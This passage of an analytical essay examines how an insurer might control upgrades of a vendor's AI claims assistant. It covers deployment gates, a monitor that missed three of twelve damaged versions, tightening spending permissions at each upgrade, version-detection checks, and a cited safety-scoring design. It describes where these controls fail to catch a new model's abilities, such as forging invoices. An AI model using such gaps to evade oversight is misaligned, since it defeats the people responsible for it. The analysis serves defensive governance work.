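Qin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested a simpler gate on a different simulated robot. It stopped all 12 versions they had deliberately damaged. They acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, because the damage reduced the robot's reward by at least 16% and the gate rejected any drop of more than 10%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, with rates from 0% to 50% across four runs. When they removed the gate and relied on a monitor to restore the old version, the monitor missed three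 of the 12, all in the same run.

Both studies mainly tested whether a gate can stop a version that is worse in some respect, but the insurer needs to catch a version that is better at something. The simpler gate would accept any improvement in reward. The policy check in *Governed Capability Evolution* might block a skill that requests new permissions, but the vendor's new model can forge invoices with the permissions the assistant already has. The insurer would have to add its false-claim test to the gate, which could then detect the new ability only as reliably as that test does.

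A gate also has to control when a new version becomes active. The first stage in *Governed Capability Evolution* is to register a new version while it is still inactive, but the insurer's vendor activated the new model first. If the insurer requested a fixed snapshot, it could run such a gate. The new version could draft replies to a month of live claims before anyone approved the change, while customers received only the old version's replies.

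### Tightening permissions at each upgrade

Supporters of limits on effects reasonably argue that the insurer can avoid a nearly useless assistant by setting permissions to suit the current model and tightening them whenever a more capable one arrives. It might cut the daily total from £20,000 to £1,500 on the day of an upgrade and raise it again after testing. This would cost little and limit losses while the insurer knows least about the new model.

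But the insurer can tighten permissions on the right day only if it knows about the upgrade. That depends on how the vendor discloses changes, and a customer that requests the model by an alias may get no notice. The £20,000 total would then still apply to the upgraded model, though nobody had chosen it for that model.

Designs meant to work with any model have the same dependence. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) separates the component that proposes actions from an external one that scores their safety. An enforcement layer blocks unsafe proposals and halts a proposal if its score is too uncertain or if auditors have examined too few similar cases. Operators can correct many failures by updating the external parts, without retraining the model. The design is largely untested, but halting unfamiliar cases is a sensible precaution when a new model proposes things the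 old one never did.

However, Malomgré and Simoens also want operators to monitor how the system's decisions shift with each version of the proposing component, which requires knowing the version. The Next Web recommends a log that records which model took part in each action, but the insurer could enter only the model's alias, not its version.

The insurer could instead make low permissions the default. The assistant would get the £20,000 total only while a reliable check confirmed that the approved version was running, and would fall back to £1,500 if the check failed or returned no result. A missed notice would then inconvenience the insurer without leaving it exposed. This still depends on detecting a change of version, and a better scaffold or a larger inference budget would pass the check because neither changes the version. The insurer would have to keep the £1,500 total permanently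 to avoid relying on detection.
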